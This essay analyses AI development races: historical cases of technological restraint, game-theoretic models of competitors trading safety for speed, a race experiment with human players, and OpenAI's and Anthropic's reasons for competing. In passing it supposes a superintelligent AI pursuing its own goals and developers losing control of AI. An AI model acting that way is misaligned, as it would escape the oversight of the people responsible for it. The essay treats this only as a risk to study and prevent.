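This is the closest of these examples to pacing. Scientists paused their research briefly, used the time to work out safeguards, and then continued. But the pause only worked for open research. While Western biologists were debating how to keep altered bacteria from escaping, Biopreparat was starting to use the same techniques to make plague and other diseases more dangerous.

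### Counting the technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate states' restraint because historians write more about weapons that exist than about weapons that don't. People often assume afterward that unbuilt technologies could never have worked. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust". Nobody built the 10-gigaton bomb that Teller planned, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

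Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and subjectively rated how strong the restraint was and how well each case applies to AGI. He warns that many need much more study. In a forum version of the essay, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint, and lessons for AI*, he adds that he has not yet concluded that restraint is the right strategy for AI.

The list shows that restraint is possible, but not how common it is. To estimate that, Maas would need to start with a list of tempting and dangerous technologies, chosen without knowing what became of them, and count how many were built. Many of his cases also have little to do with danger. He includes the flying shuttle, a simple weaving tool that nobody seems to have thought of for thousands of years, and electric cars, which he says lost out partly because Americans saw gasoline cars as more masculine. Poor batteries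 may be a better explanation. By his own account, only a few of the decisions seem to reflect genuine concern about risk, treaties, international standing or public pressure.

The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower definition. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, it looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mainly fall on others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, so their sample isn't random either. As of October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three cases the group had investigated and 11 plausible ones it hadn't. It also listed three other failures to pursue something valuable, including the "AI winters", when funding for AI fell sharply.

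The three investigated cases involve a lot of money:

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | Large countries and global organizations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives for COVID-19 |

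These estimates partly answer the common objection that people have only ever abandoned technologies worth much less than AI. But most of the benefits of geoengineering or faster vaccine trials would go to the public rather than to whoever took the risk, whereas an AI company can sell what it builds. Countries that gave up nuclear power also had little to fear from neighbors that kept it. Germany closed its reactors while France ran dozens, and this didn't give France power over Germany. A government that expects AI to give its rival a decisive strategic advantage would have much more to fear if it gave up AI and the rival didn't.

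Maas accepts much of the objection. In the Verfassungsblog essay, he notes that countries and companies have more easily abandoned technologies that would take a long time to build and earn nothing until finished, that a single institution controlled, or that the public disliked. AI fits this description poorly, mainly because companies can make money from each new model long before they reach superintelligence.

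### What made restraint last

Countries have mostly given up things they could do without. When Nixon renounced biological weapons, the United States still had nuclear ones, and the governments that stopped testing nuclear weapons in the air could still test them underground. Their restraint was still meaningful, because military officers and scientists often wanted to continue. But we can learn little from these cases about whether a government would give up something it believed it needed to survive.

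Bans also held better when others could see violations. The ban on atmospheric tests has outlasted the Soviet Union, while the Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop a program that rivals couldn't see. Restrictions were also easier to maintain when few could produce the technology. Only four countries had tested a nuclear weapon by 1963, and only a few laboratories could do the experiments that worried Berg. But the American government failed to control encryption in the 1990s, when a graduate student could write a strong program. *Restricting dangerous research* recounts how the government promoted the Clipper Chip, which encrypted calls but let the police listen in, and abandoned it in 1996 after a backlash. That same year, a federal court sided with Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wanted to publish his own encryption program.

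The taboo against germ warfare didn't stop the Soviet Union from making the weapons, but it was one reason to hide them. Weapons can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about them, and Zilinskas points out that the Soviets gave up deterrence for the sake of secrecy. A taboo can therefore make a weapon less valuable even to a government that violates it.

None of these agreements destroyed the knowledge needed to build the technology, and biologists today could make far worse weapons than those Nixon gave up. Restraint has usually meant delay, or a decision by particular countries not to use what they knew. Delay is enough if people need time to make something safe, as at Asilomar, but not if the technology will be just as dangerous whenever it comes. The AI leaders who called for a slowdown in 2026 were asking for time rather than a permanent ban.

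Bostrom's distinction between having a capability and using it is also less reassuring for superintelligence than for bombs. A government can store a warhead for decades without using it, but a superintelligent system that pursued its own goals might be dangerous as soon as somebody switched it on. The decision to build it would therefore matter more than any later decision about how to use it.

The longest government ban among Maas's examples is the Tokugawa shoguns' ban on firearms in Japan, which he says lasted 250 years. Historians disagree about how strict it was, but Japan largely stopped improving its guns during a long internal peace, when it had little contact with foreign powers. In 1853, American warships arrived with modern cannon, and within a few years Japanese leaders were hurrying to buy and build their own.

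## When does racing lower the risk, and when does it raise it?

Racing can be the safer choice if a rival is likely enough to build the technology anyway. A simple calculation shows how likely that has to be. It uses four numbers:

- r is the chance of catastrophe if we race and win.
- u is the chance of catastrophe if our rival builds the technology without having to hurry.
- e is the share of the world's value that we would lose if our rival built it safely but used it in ways we think are bad.
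- q is the chance that our rival builds it if we abstain.

Count a world where nobody builds the technology as 1 and a catastrophe as 0. Racing and winning is then worth 1 − r. If we abstain, there is a 1 − q chance that nobody builds it. Otherwise our rival does, which is worth (1 − u)(1 − e) on average. Racing is better only if

r < q[1 − (1 − u)(1 − e)]

Suppose u is 0.2 and e is 0.3, so the part in square brackets is 0.44. If racing and winning carries a 10% risk, racing is better once q is above about 0.23. If it carries a 40% risk, q has to be above about 0.91, so we would need to be nearly certain that our rival would go ahead without us. Now suppose the rival would be more careful, with u at 0.1. The part in brackets falls to 0.37, and racing at a 40% risk is worse even if the rival is certain to build.

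This leaves out the chance that we race and lose. Suppose we have only an even chance of winning, and the competition raises our rival's risk from 20% to 30%. If our own risk is 10%, racing is worth about 0.7 instead of 0.9, and q has to be above about 0.69 to justify it, three times the earlier threshold.

The calculation also leaves out the technology's benefits, which favor building it. If a safe version would make the world worth 1.2, building it at a 10% risk is worth 1.08, which is better than a world without it. But then we should build it even without a rival, and we don't need the argument about rivals.

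People disagree widely about e because they disagree about what a lead in AI is worth. But the biggest simplification is treating r as a fixed number. In a real race, r depends on how much safety each competitor gives up to win, which depends on how much it expects the others to give up.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

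A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, these effects balance when safety equals µ/(en), or 1 if that is lower, where e is the enmity between teams and µ reflects how much skill matters to the outcome. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety, while a higher µ means more, because a team gains less by cutting safety when skill matters more.

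Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
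| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, disaster is more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, since a strong team will probably win without them. But a weak team is unlikely to win, because all the others would have to be weak too, so the winner has seldom taken big risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes big risks whenever the second team is close behind, even if both are strong. At full enmity, if the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level above 0.3, the second team can overtake it by dropping all precautions. So the leader chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

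However, public information can be safer than private if µ and enmity are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% when the teams know each other's capabilities and 78% when each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if capabilities are private and µ is high, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were effectively in the safest of the three situations, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. That is no longer a good description. Frontier AI companies can test one another's released models, although they can't see what their rivals use internally.

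The model counts against the net-effect premise. With µ at 2 and full enmity, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities take no risks, but adding a third team raises the chance of disaster to 33%. However, the model can't test the better-hands premise, because all the teams care equally about avoiding disaster and differ only in capability. Someone who founds a careful AI company is betting that it will accept less risk than its rivals would in the same position.

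Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors mean more danger. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, every firm keeps racing even though it expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this makes disaster more likely depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. They also find that a cautious public project could improve matters in some circumstances, which gives some support to the idea that a careful newcomer can help.

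### Luck, and what rivals know

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model of two states, the chance of winning depends on the size of a state's lead and on a number m, which they call decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

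A state with a lead of 0.5 has a 62% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 99% chance if m is 10. Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because a state gains more by cutting safety to get slightly ahead.

Luck also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. They may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop precautions. Armstrong and colleagues found that the second effect can be stronger when small leads decide the race. The first is stronger when luck matters more, so public information is then safer than private. In an example with enmity at 0.9, the switch happens when m is about 6, which gives a state with a lead of 0.1 a 65% chance of winning.

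So it matters whether a small lead in AI is decisive. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement to turn a lead of a few months into permanent dominance should think m is high and worry about rivals finding out that they are close. Someone who expects followers to catch up easily should worry less about this.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap, when the United States wrongly believed it was behind, to show how hidden capabilities can cause a race. They contrast this with Sputnik, which publicly showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space and led the Americans to rush their own satellite into orbit four months later. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, since the paper has only one case for each combination of information and distance between the rivals.

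Another of their examples is weak. They suggest that the United States paid less attention to safety as it became surer that it could build an atomic bomb, and cite its decision to go ahead with the Trinity test despite Teller's fear that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But by then most of the physicists were already satisfied that it would not.

They also consider what happens if the loser's work can cause a disaster too, for example because both states have to run dangerous tests. Each state then cuts safety further, since its precautions lower its own chance of winning but also protect its rival. In that case, winning carefully isn't enough to make the world safe, because the winner's precautions don't protect anybody from an accident in the loser's laboratory.

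### What kind of game is it?

People disagree about what competitors would gain by racing, even when they don't use a formal model of safety. A race is a prisoner's dilemma if each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the case for racing to AGI, a central part of which, they say, is the claim that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

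The main alternative is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if the other will, and a rabbit otherwise. Both outcomes are stable, but both hunters prefer the stag.

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, shows how one game can turn into the other as the danger grows. Each side starts with ten units of wealth, and building costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a side that builds alone takes everything the other has. In what Grace calls a suicide race, everybody loses everything if anyone builds. In between is a "safety-or-suicide race", in which building has a 50% chance of destroying everything and otherwise works as it does in the arms race. Our average gains and losses are:

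| Game | Neither builds | Only we build | Only they build | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, because building is better whatever our rival does. The safety-or-suicide race is a stag hunt, because we should hold back if our rival holds back (0 is better than −1) but build if our rival builds (−6 is better than −10). In the suicide race, we should never build. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of destruction passes 45%, and the stag hunt becomes a suicide race at 90%. Grace made up the payoffs, and points out that human extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of building AI, so the real thresholds could be much lower.

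Each game calls for a different kind of coordination. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to break an agreement even if it is sure the other will keep it, so the agreement needs penalties or something else that changes the payoffs. In a stag hunt, a side that is sure the other will hold back has no reason to cheat, so the governments or companies mainly need a way to check on each other, and perhaps time to build trust. In a suicide race, they don't need an agreement as long as they understand the danger. Grace compares this to the way the whole world "coordinates" on not eating sand.

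In Grace's Trojan horse race, people race even though the winner may lose too. If they think they are in an arms race but are really in a suicide race, the most useful thing anyone can do is persuade them that they are wrong. But many people who favor racing understand that AI might kill everyone, and think the chance is low enough, or the prize big enough, to justify the risk.

### How dangerous does AI have to be?

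*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives a formula for when the game changes. Let W be the value of winning the race and D the size of the loss if the winner can't control its AI. If our rival holds back, building alone is worth it only if the chance of losing control is below

W / (W + D)

If losing control is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more, which would make the race a stag hunt if they think losing control is at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

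The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose to a rival because it covers only what we should do if the rival holds back, in which case nobody can beat us. But fear of losing is the most common reason for racing. If we aren't sure the rival will hold back, how much we would lose matters a great deal.

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argues that AGI is unlike nuclear weapons because building it and using it are the same action, so if a rival secretly builds an AI that works, it is too late to respond. The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that an arms control agreement on superintelligence would be very unstable because "breakout" is too easy and being months behind could mean being left behind permanently. These are good reasons to doubt that countries could trust each other enough to stop, but they don't show that a country would want to cheat if it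 could be sure its rival was complying.

A commenter raised a stronger objection, that winning might be worth more than the post assumes. Someone who thinks superintelligence would let them live almost forever, or spread their values across the universe, might value winning more than they fear losing control. If W is twice D, the threshold rises to 67%. The commenter thinks actual decision-makers are unlikely to reason about the universe in this way, but that some may care a lot about living longer.

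*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also describes a race to superintelligence as a kind of stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. Even a completely selfish government should worry about human extinction, because its own country would not survive it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion about danger. In its model, a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rational competitors deploy AI even though its expected value, allowing for the risk, is negative. The model is meant for races in which the winner gets nearly everything but the catastrophe hits everyone. If our rival is going to deploy its AI regardless, we face the risk of catastrophe whether or not we race, but racing gives us a chance at the prize. The paper suggests legal liability designed to give developers a reason to hold back before they deploy an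 unsafe system.

The two sides of the debate assume different things about the rival. A greater danger is a reason for both competitors to stop if the rival might stop. But if the rival will build the technology anyway, and the danger is the same whether one competitor builds it or both do, that danger is no reason for the other to hold back.

But the risk may change when we join the race. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1 and losing control of AI is worth −9, and that our rival has a 20% chance of losing control if it races alone. If we stay out, our average outcome is −2.6. If we join with an even chance of winning and the risk stays at 20%, our average outcome is −1.8, so joining is better. But if competition raises the risk to 30%, the average falls to −2.7, and we should stay out even though our rival is racing. In this example, joining stops being worthwhile once it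 adds about 9 percentage points to the risk. The decision therefore depends on the net-effect premise, which neither side can settle by choosing a name for the game.

Our safety work might also help the rival. In one of Grace's models, AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Our rival puts everything into speed, and would handle the future slightly worse than we would. If we do the same, we have an even chance of finishing first. If we put everything into safety, we have no chance of finishing first, but half of our safety work carries over to the rival's AI. The best choice is still to put everything into safety, because winning without any safety work would be worse than losing to a rival that has half of ours. Grace says the model is probably not very good, and the answer depends heavily on how much of our safety work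 the rival would use.

### When one side is behind

The games so far mostly treat the competitors as equals, but one of them is usually ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Depending on how far apart they are and how much they fear a catastrophe, both may want to race, both may want to pause, or they may be in a stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues call a fourth situation subversion. The leader wants to pause because it expects to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Reassuring the laggard that the leader has really stopped would then make things worse, because the laggard is hoping the leader will stop.

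Two of the seven authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. They acknowledge that there is little room for an agreement now, but argue that the room is growing as people become more worried about losing control. Whether it grows depends on what governments believe, and most of the paper's evidence about that comes from experts and the public.

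The risk depends on how hostile the laggard is, as well as how far behind it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A very hostile laggard close behind the leader cuts corners to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. So a leader that extends its lead to make everyone safer might raise the risk instead, unless it gets so far ahead that the laggard gives up.

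### Can rivals slow down together?

In most of these models, the competitors choose only once, but real companies can watch each other and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep advancing their technology until they decide to stop for good. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does, but every advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, each firm wants to continue whatever the other does, but if it is high enough, each wants to stop as long as the other stops too.

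When the firms can immediately see each other stop, they eventually stop. A firm that stops at the right moment knows that its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue. If firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same can happen if each firm doubts that the other is rational enough to stop. Faster detection isn't always better, though, because each firm may then be tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

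In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published two months later, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of that research. If the danger is low, pacing can't last, because either firm would do better by racing. If it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are stable. If it is high, the firms can sustain pacing, but constant racing is no longer stable.

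The thresholds depend on how fast safety research advances. In one version, a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them. If safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development, pacing becomes possible when the rate of disaster reaches 0.5 per unit of time, and permanent racing stops being stable above 1. If safety research advances at 90% of that speed, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms give up little by pacing and so will do it in response to a smaller danger. Between the two thresholds, pacing is harder to maintain if firms can hide their newest models for a long time, since a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival finds out.

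Armstrong and colleagues' warning, which seems to contradict this, is about a different kind of information. Their teams choose their safety levels once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see a rival slow down and slow down in response. A scheme that let companies confirm one another's restraint without revealing exactly how capable their models were might get most of the benefit with less of the danger.

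Some AI leaders have described their situation as something like a stag hunt. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said that he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Nobody was offering them such a pause, so their answers are only weak evidence of what they would do.

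### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing one other participant to develop a technology. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5.

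Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players didn't know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. But winners and tied players could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

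In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum risk, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would get 68 each, but they would lose it all nine times out of ten, so they would average about 7. Cooperation was therefore much better for both. But the race was also extremely decisive, in Emery-Xu and colleagues' terms, because if one player always chose Safe, the other could win the whole prize with a single Unsafe move, at only a 10% risk of a setback.

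Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one. They found no difference. People's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either. Participants with a 10% maximum, a group that the researchers added later, do seem to have chosen Unsafe more often than the others. (One caption in the paper has this the other way round, but the statistics point to more Unsafe play at 10%.)

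The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was that people copied their rivals. Among participants who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. A different analysis allowed for some pairs being more aggressive than others throughout. In that analysis, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. So some of the apparent copying may have come from pairs in which both people were inclined to take risks.

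The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant, and no longer so when the researchers left out what participants had done in the first round. After a player had chosen Unsafe, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. The result fits the theory that players who fall behind take risks to catch up, but another experiment designed to test that theory would be much better evidence.

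These results are hard to apply directly to AI companies or governments. The participants were individuals playing for small stakes, and 44% of those in the main analysis were from South Africa. Companies and governments have advisers, laws, reputations and much more time to think, although they have shareholders or voters who may push them to go faster. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have played without one.

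The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a company that cuts corners on AI may endanger its rivals and everyone else. Someone who cares little about other people might then take more risks, while two rivals who both feared a shared disaster might find it easier to hold back. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing whether monitoring, binding commitments or a coordinated slowdown would stop players from copying each other's Unsafe moves.

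## How did AI companies come to rely on the argument?

Sam Altman applied the argument to rival companies before he had an AI company of his own. On May 25, 2015, while running the startup investor Y Combinator, he wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same message, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces, he asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so people. The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and the staff would get startup-like pay.

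OpenAI began that December with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. The email became public because of a later court case between the two men, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects it with many others.

Altman's email contains the inevitability premise and a preference about who should be first. He didn't explain why his group would be more careful than Google, or ask whether a new competitor would make Google hurry. A full defense would be too much to expect of a short email, but the company version of the argument depends most on the two premises he left out.

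### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

If the point is to have AI built responsibly, a company should be glad when another responsible developer is ahead. OpenAI accepted this in its 2018 charter, promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

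This was a serious promise, because it would have ended a race when it was most dangerous. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and people who started a company because they distrusted the leader may find it hard to trust the next leader. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough, so it planned to compete hard until the promise took effect.

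*Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the promise as one way OpenAI had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. But Altman did not repeat it when he set out the company's principles again in April 2026. In *Our principles*, he wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further (Altman, 2026). This is broader in that the other efforts don't have to be ahead, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to giving up the race to anyone. OpenAI doesn't seem to have ever invoked the original promise.

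### Why Anthropic wanted to be at the frontier

Former OpenAI researchers led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in January 2021, according to EA Crux Project's *Anthropic*. Their company became another competitor about five years after OpenAI was founded to keep Google from being first.

Anthropic made a different case from Altman's in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), writing that it existed largely because safety researchers need to work on the most capable models. It argued that some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how all safety methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will require large models. Anthropic added that renting access to another company's model wouldn't be enough, because researchers have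 to develop a model themselves to study its inner workings or retrain it.

For this kind of research, Anthropic only has to be close enough to the leaders to study similar systems. But staying close is expensive, so the company has to attract investors and customers, who want the best model.

Anthropic wrote that it had to balance the risk of speeding up dangerous technology through its own safety research against the risk of being so cautious that the most careful researchers only ever saw outdated systems. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak found it unpersuasive because it didn't discuss anyone's incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all have enormous incentives to accelerate. He wrote that it also didn't discuss how Anthropic would affect other laboratories. He is right that this is the biggest gap. Anthropic named the danger but didn't say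 how large it might be, or what would persuade it that it had got the balance wrong.

The essay does describe how the value of Anthropic's work depends on how hard safety is. If it is easy, disaster is unlikely whatever Anthropic does. If it is difficult but possible, a company that finds safe methods and spreads them could matter a lot. If it is practically impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and warn others. The case for joining the race is strongest in the middle scenario. In the worst scenario, Anthropic would have helped to bring the danger closer, and could make up for it only if governments and rivals believed the warning and stopped.

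Anthropic expected to influence its rivals through a "race to the top". In September 2023, it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI Safety Levels modeled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More dangerous models would need stricter safeguards, and Anthropic could not train more powerful models until those safeguards were ready. A company that wanted to get ahead would then have to solve its safety problems first. Anthropic (2023) hoped that other frontier companies would adopt the same standard, so that competition would push all of them toward safety.

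By January 2026, Amodei was also making the argument from inevitability at length. In an essay called *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that stopping it, or even slowing it much, is unrealistic. If one company held back, others would get there nearly as fast, and if all the companies in democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. He proposed denying those countries advanced chips, so that democracies would have a few years' lead and could spend some of it on building AI more carefully. (Eight months later, he called for pacing.)

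If other companies would develop the same AI nearly as fast, Anthropic can't have sped up AI by much, which supports the net-effect premise. But by the same reasoning, AI would have been delayed only slightly if Anthropic had never existed, so the case for the company depends on what it does differently from the others and whether they copy it.

### What other companies copied

Other companies did copy Anthropic's published safety framework. OpenAI (2023) released the first version of its own, the Preparedness Framework, on December 18, three months after Anthropic's. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Google DeepMind (2025) has kept revising it, most recently in April 2026. California, New York and the European Union have since moved to require by law that frontier companies write such frameworks, and OpenAI now has a separate governance framework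 for its regulatory obligations.

In its review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) counts all this as a success for the race to the top. The timing fits, but there are other explanations. Anthropic based its policy on an idea from ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tested AI models but did not build them. Leading companies had also made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that July, and governments in Britain, Europe and the United States were working on their own proposals. OpenAI might well have written a framework anyway. ARC Evals' role also suggests that people can invent a safety standard without joining the race, though having a frontier company adopt it first may have helped.

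The frameworks have had some effect on what companies do. To meet its own rules, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It turned on these safeguards in May 2025, and says that some other companies have added similar ones for biological weapons. This is better evidence for the race to the top than the documents are, because a classifier can stop somebody from getting such help. OpenAI was still using its framework in the summer of 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the framework's highest danger level for hacking.

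Anthropic admits that other parts of the plan failed. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would alarm other companies and governments into acting together, but the thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish, so the speed of the race was making its dangers harder to measure.

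### Did each newcomer speed up the others?

There is much less direct evidence about acceleration. When OpenAI's founders were planning how much money to raise, Altman and Greg Brockman had $100 million in mind. Musk wanted them to announce $1 billion to "avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", according to emails that OpenAI published (Fortune, 2024). The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. The emails show that the incumbents' spending made OpenAI more ambitious, but not that OpenAI made Google spend more.

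Some of the research by Anthropic's founders probably did speed up AI development. Anthropic recounts in *Core views* that in 2019, several members of its founding team developed scaling laws, which showed that AI improves predictably when developers make it larger and train it on more data. The same team then led the work on GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model. They did this at OpenAI, which Altman had wanted partly because he distrusted Google. One of their motives was to get systems that could read and write, so that they could study how AI handles human values. The results also showed every other company that spending more would produce a better model.

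Others might have found the same thing soon afterward. Anthropic also notes that the computing power used for the largest models was already growing tenfold a year in the mid-2010s, before GPT-3. So the newcomers did not start this growth, though they may have prolonged it.

The clearest sign of one company hurrying another came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google, which had been cautious about releasing its own chatbots, announced a competitor called Bard about ten weeks later. Even this announcement shows only that Google changed its product plans, not how much sooner anyone will build superintelligence as a result.

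Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude only when, in its words, the gap between Claude and "the public state of the art" had narrowed. This is an example of unilateral restraint, and it may have delayed the rush to chatbots by some months. It also supports Altman's original pessimism, since another company released a chatbot before the end of the year.

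Critics say that this restraint did not last. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on an effective altruism forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and employees the impression that the company would not push the frontier. It argues that Anthropic then pushed the frontier with Claude 3 Opus and later models, without clearly acknowledging the change in policy. In *Core views*, Anthropic did not promise to stay behind, but it did say that it generally kept its capabilities research private to avoid speeding up progress. That is hard to reconcile with releasing models that its rivals then have to beat.

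This evidence is suggestive at best, because chips were improving and investor interest was growing at the same time. The evidence for and against the net-effect premise is also lopsided. A company's good influence is visible when a rival publishes a document similar to its own, but the harm from faster releases is hidden because nobody can see when a company would have released its product without competition. A careful newcomer would therefore look good on the record even if it had done more harm than good.

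### Promises that depend on rivals

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. It also ruled out judging its models against other companies' models, writing in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state on its way to causing a global catastrophe.

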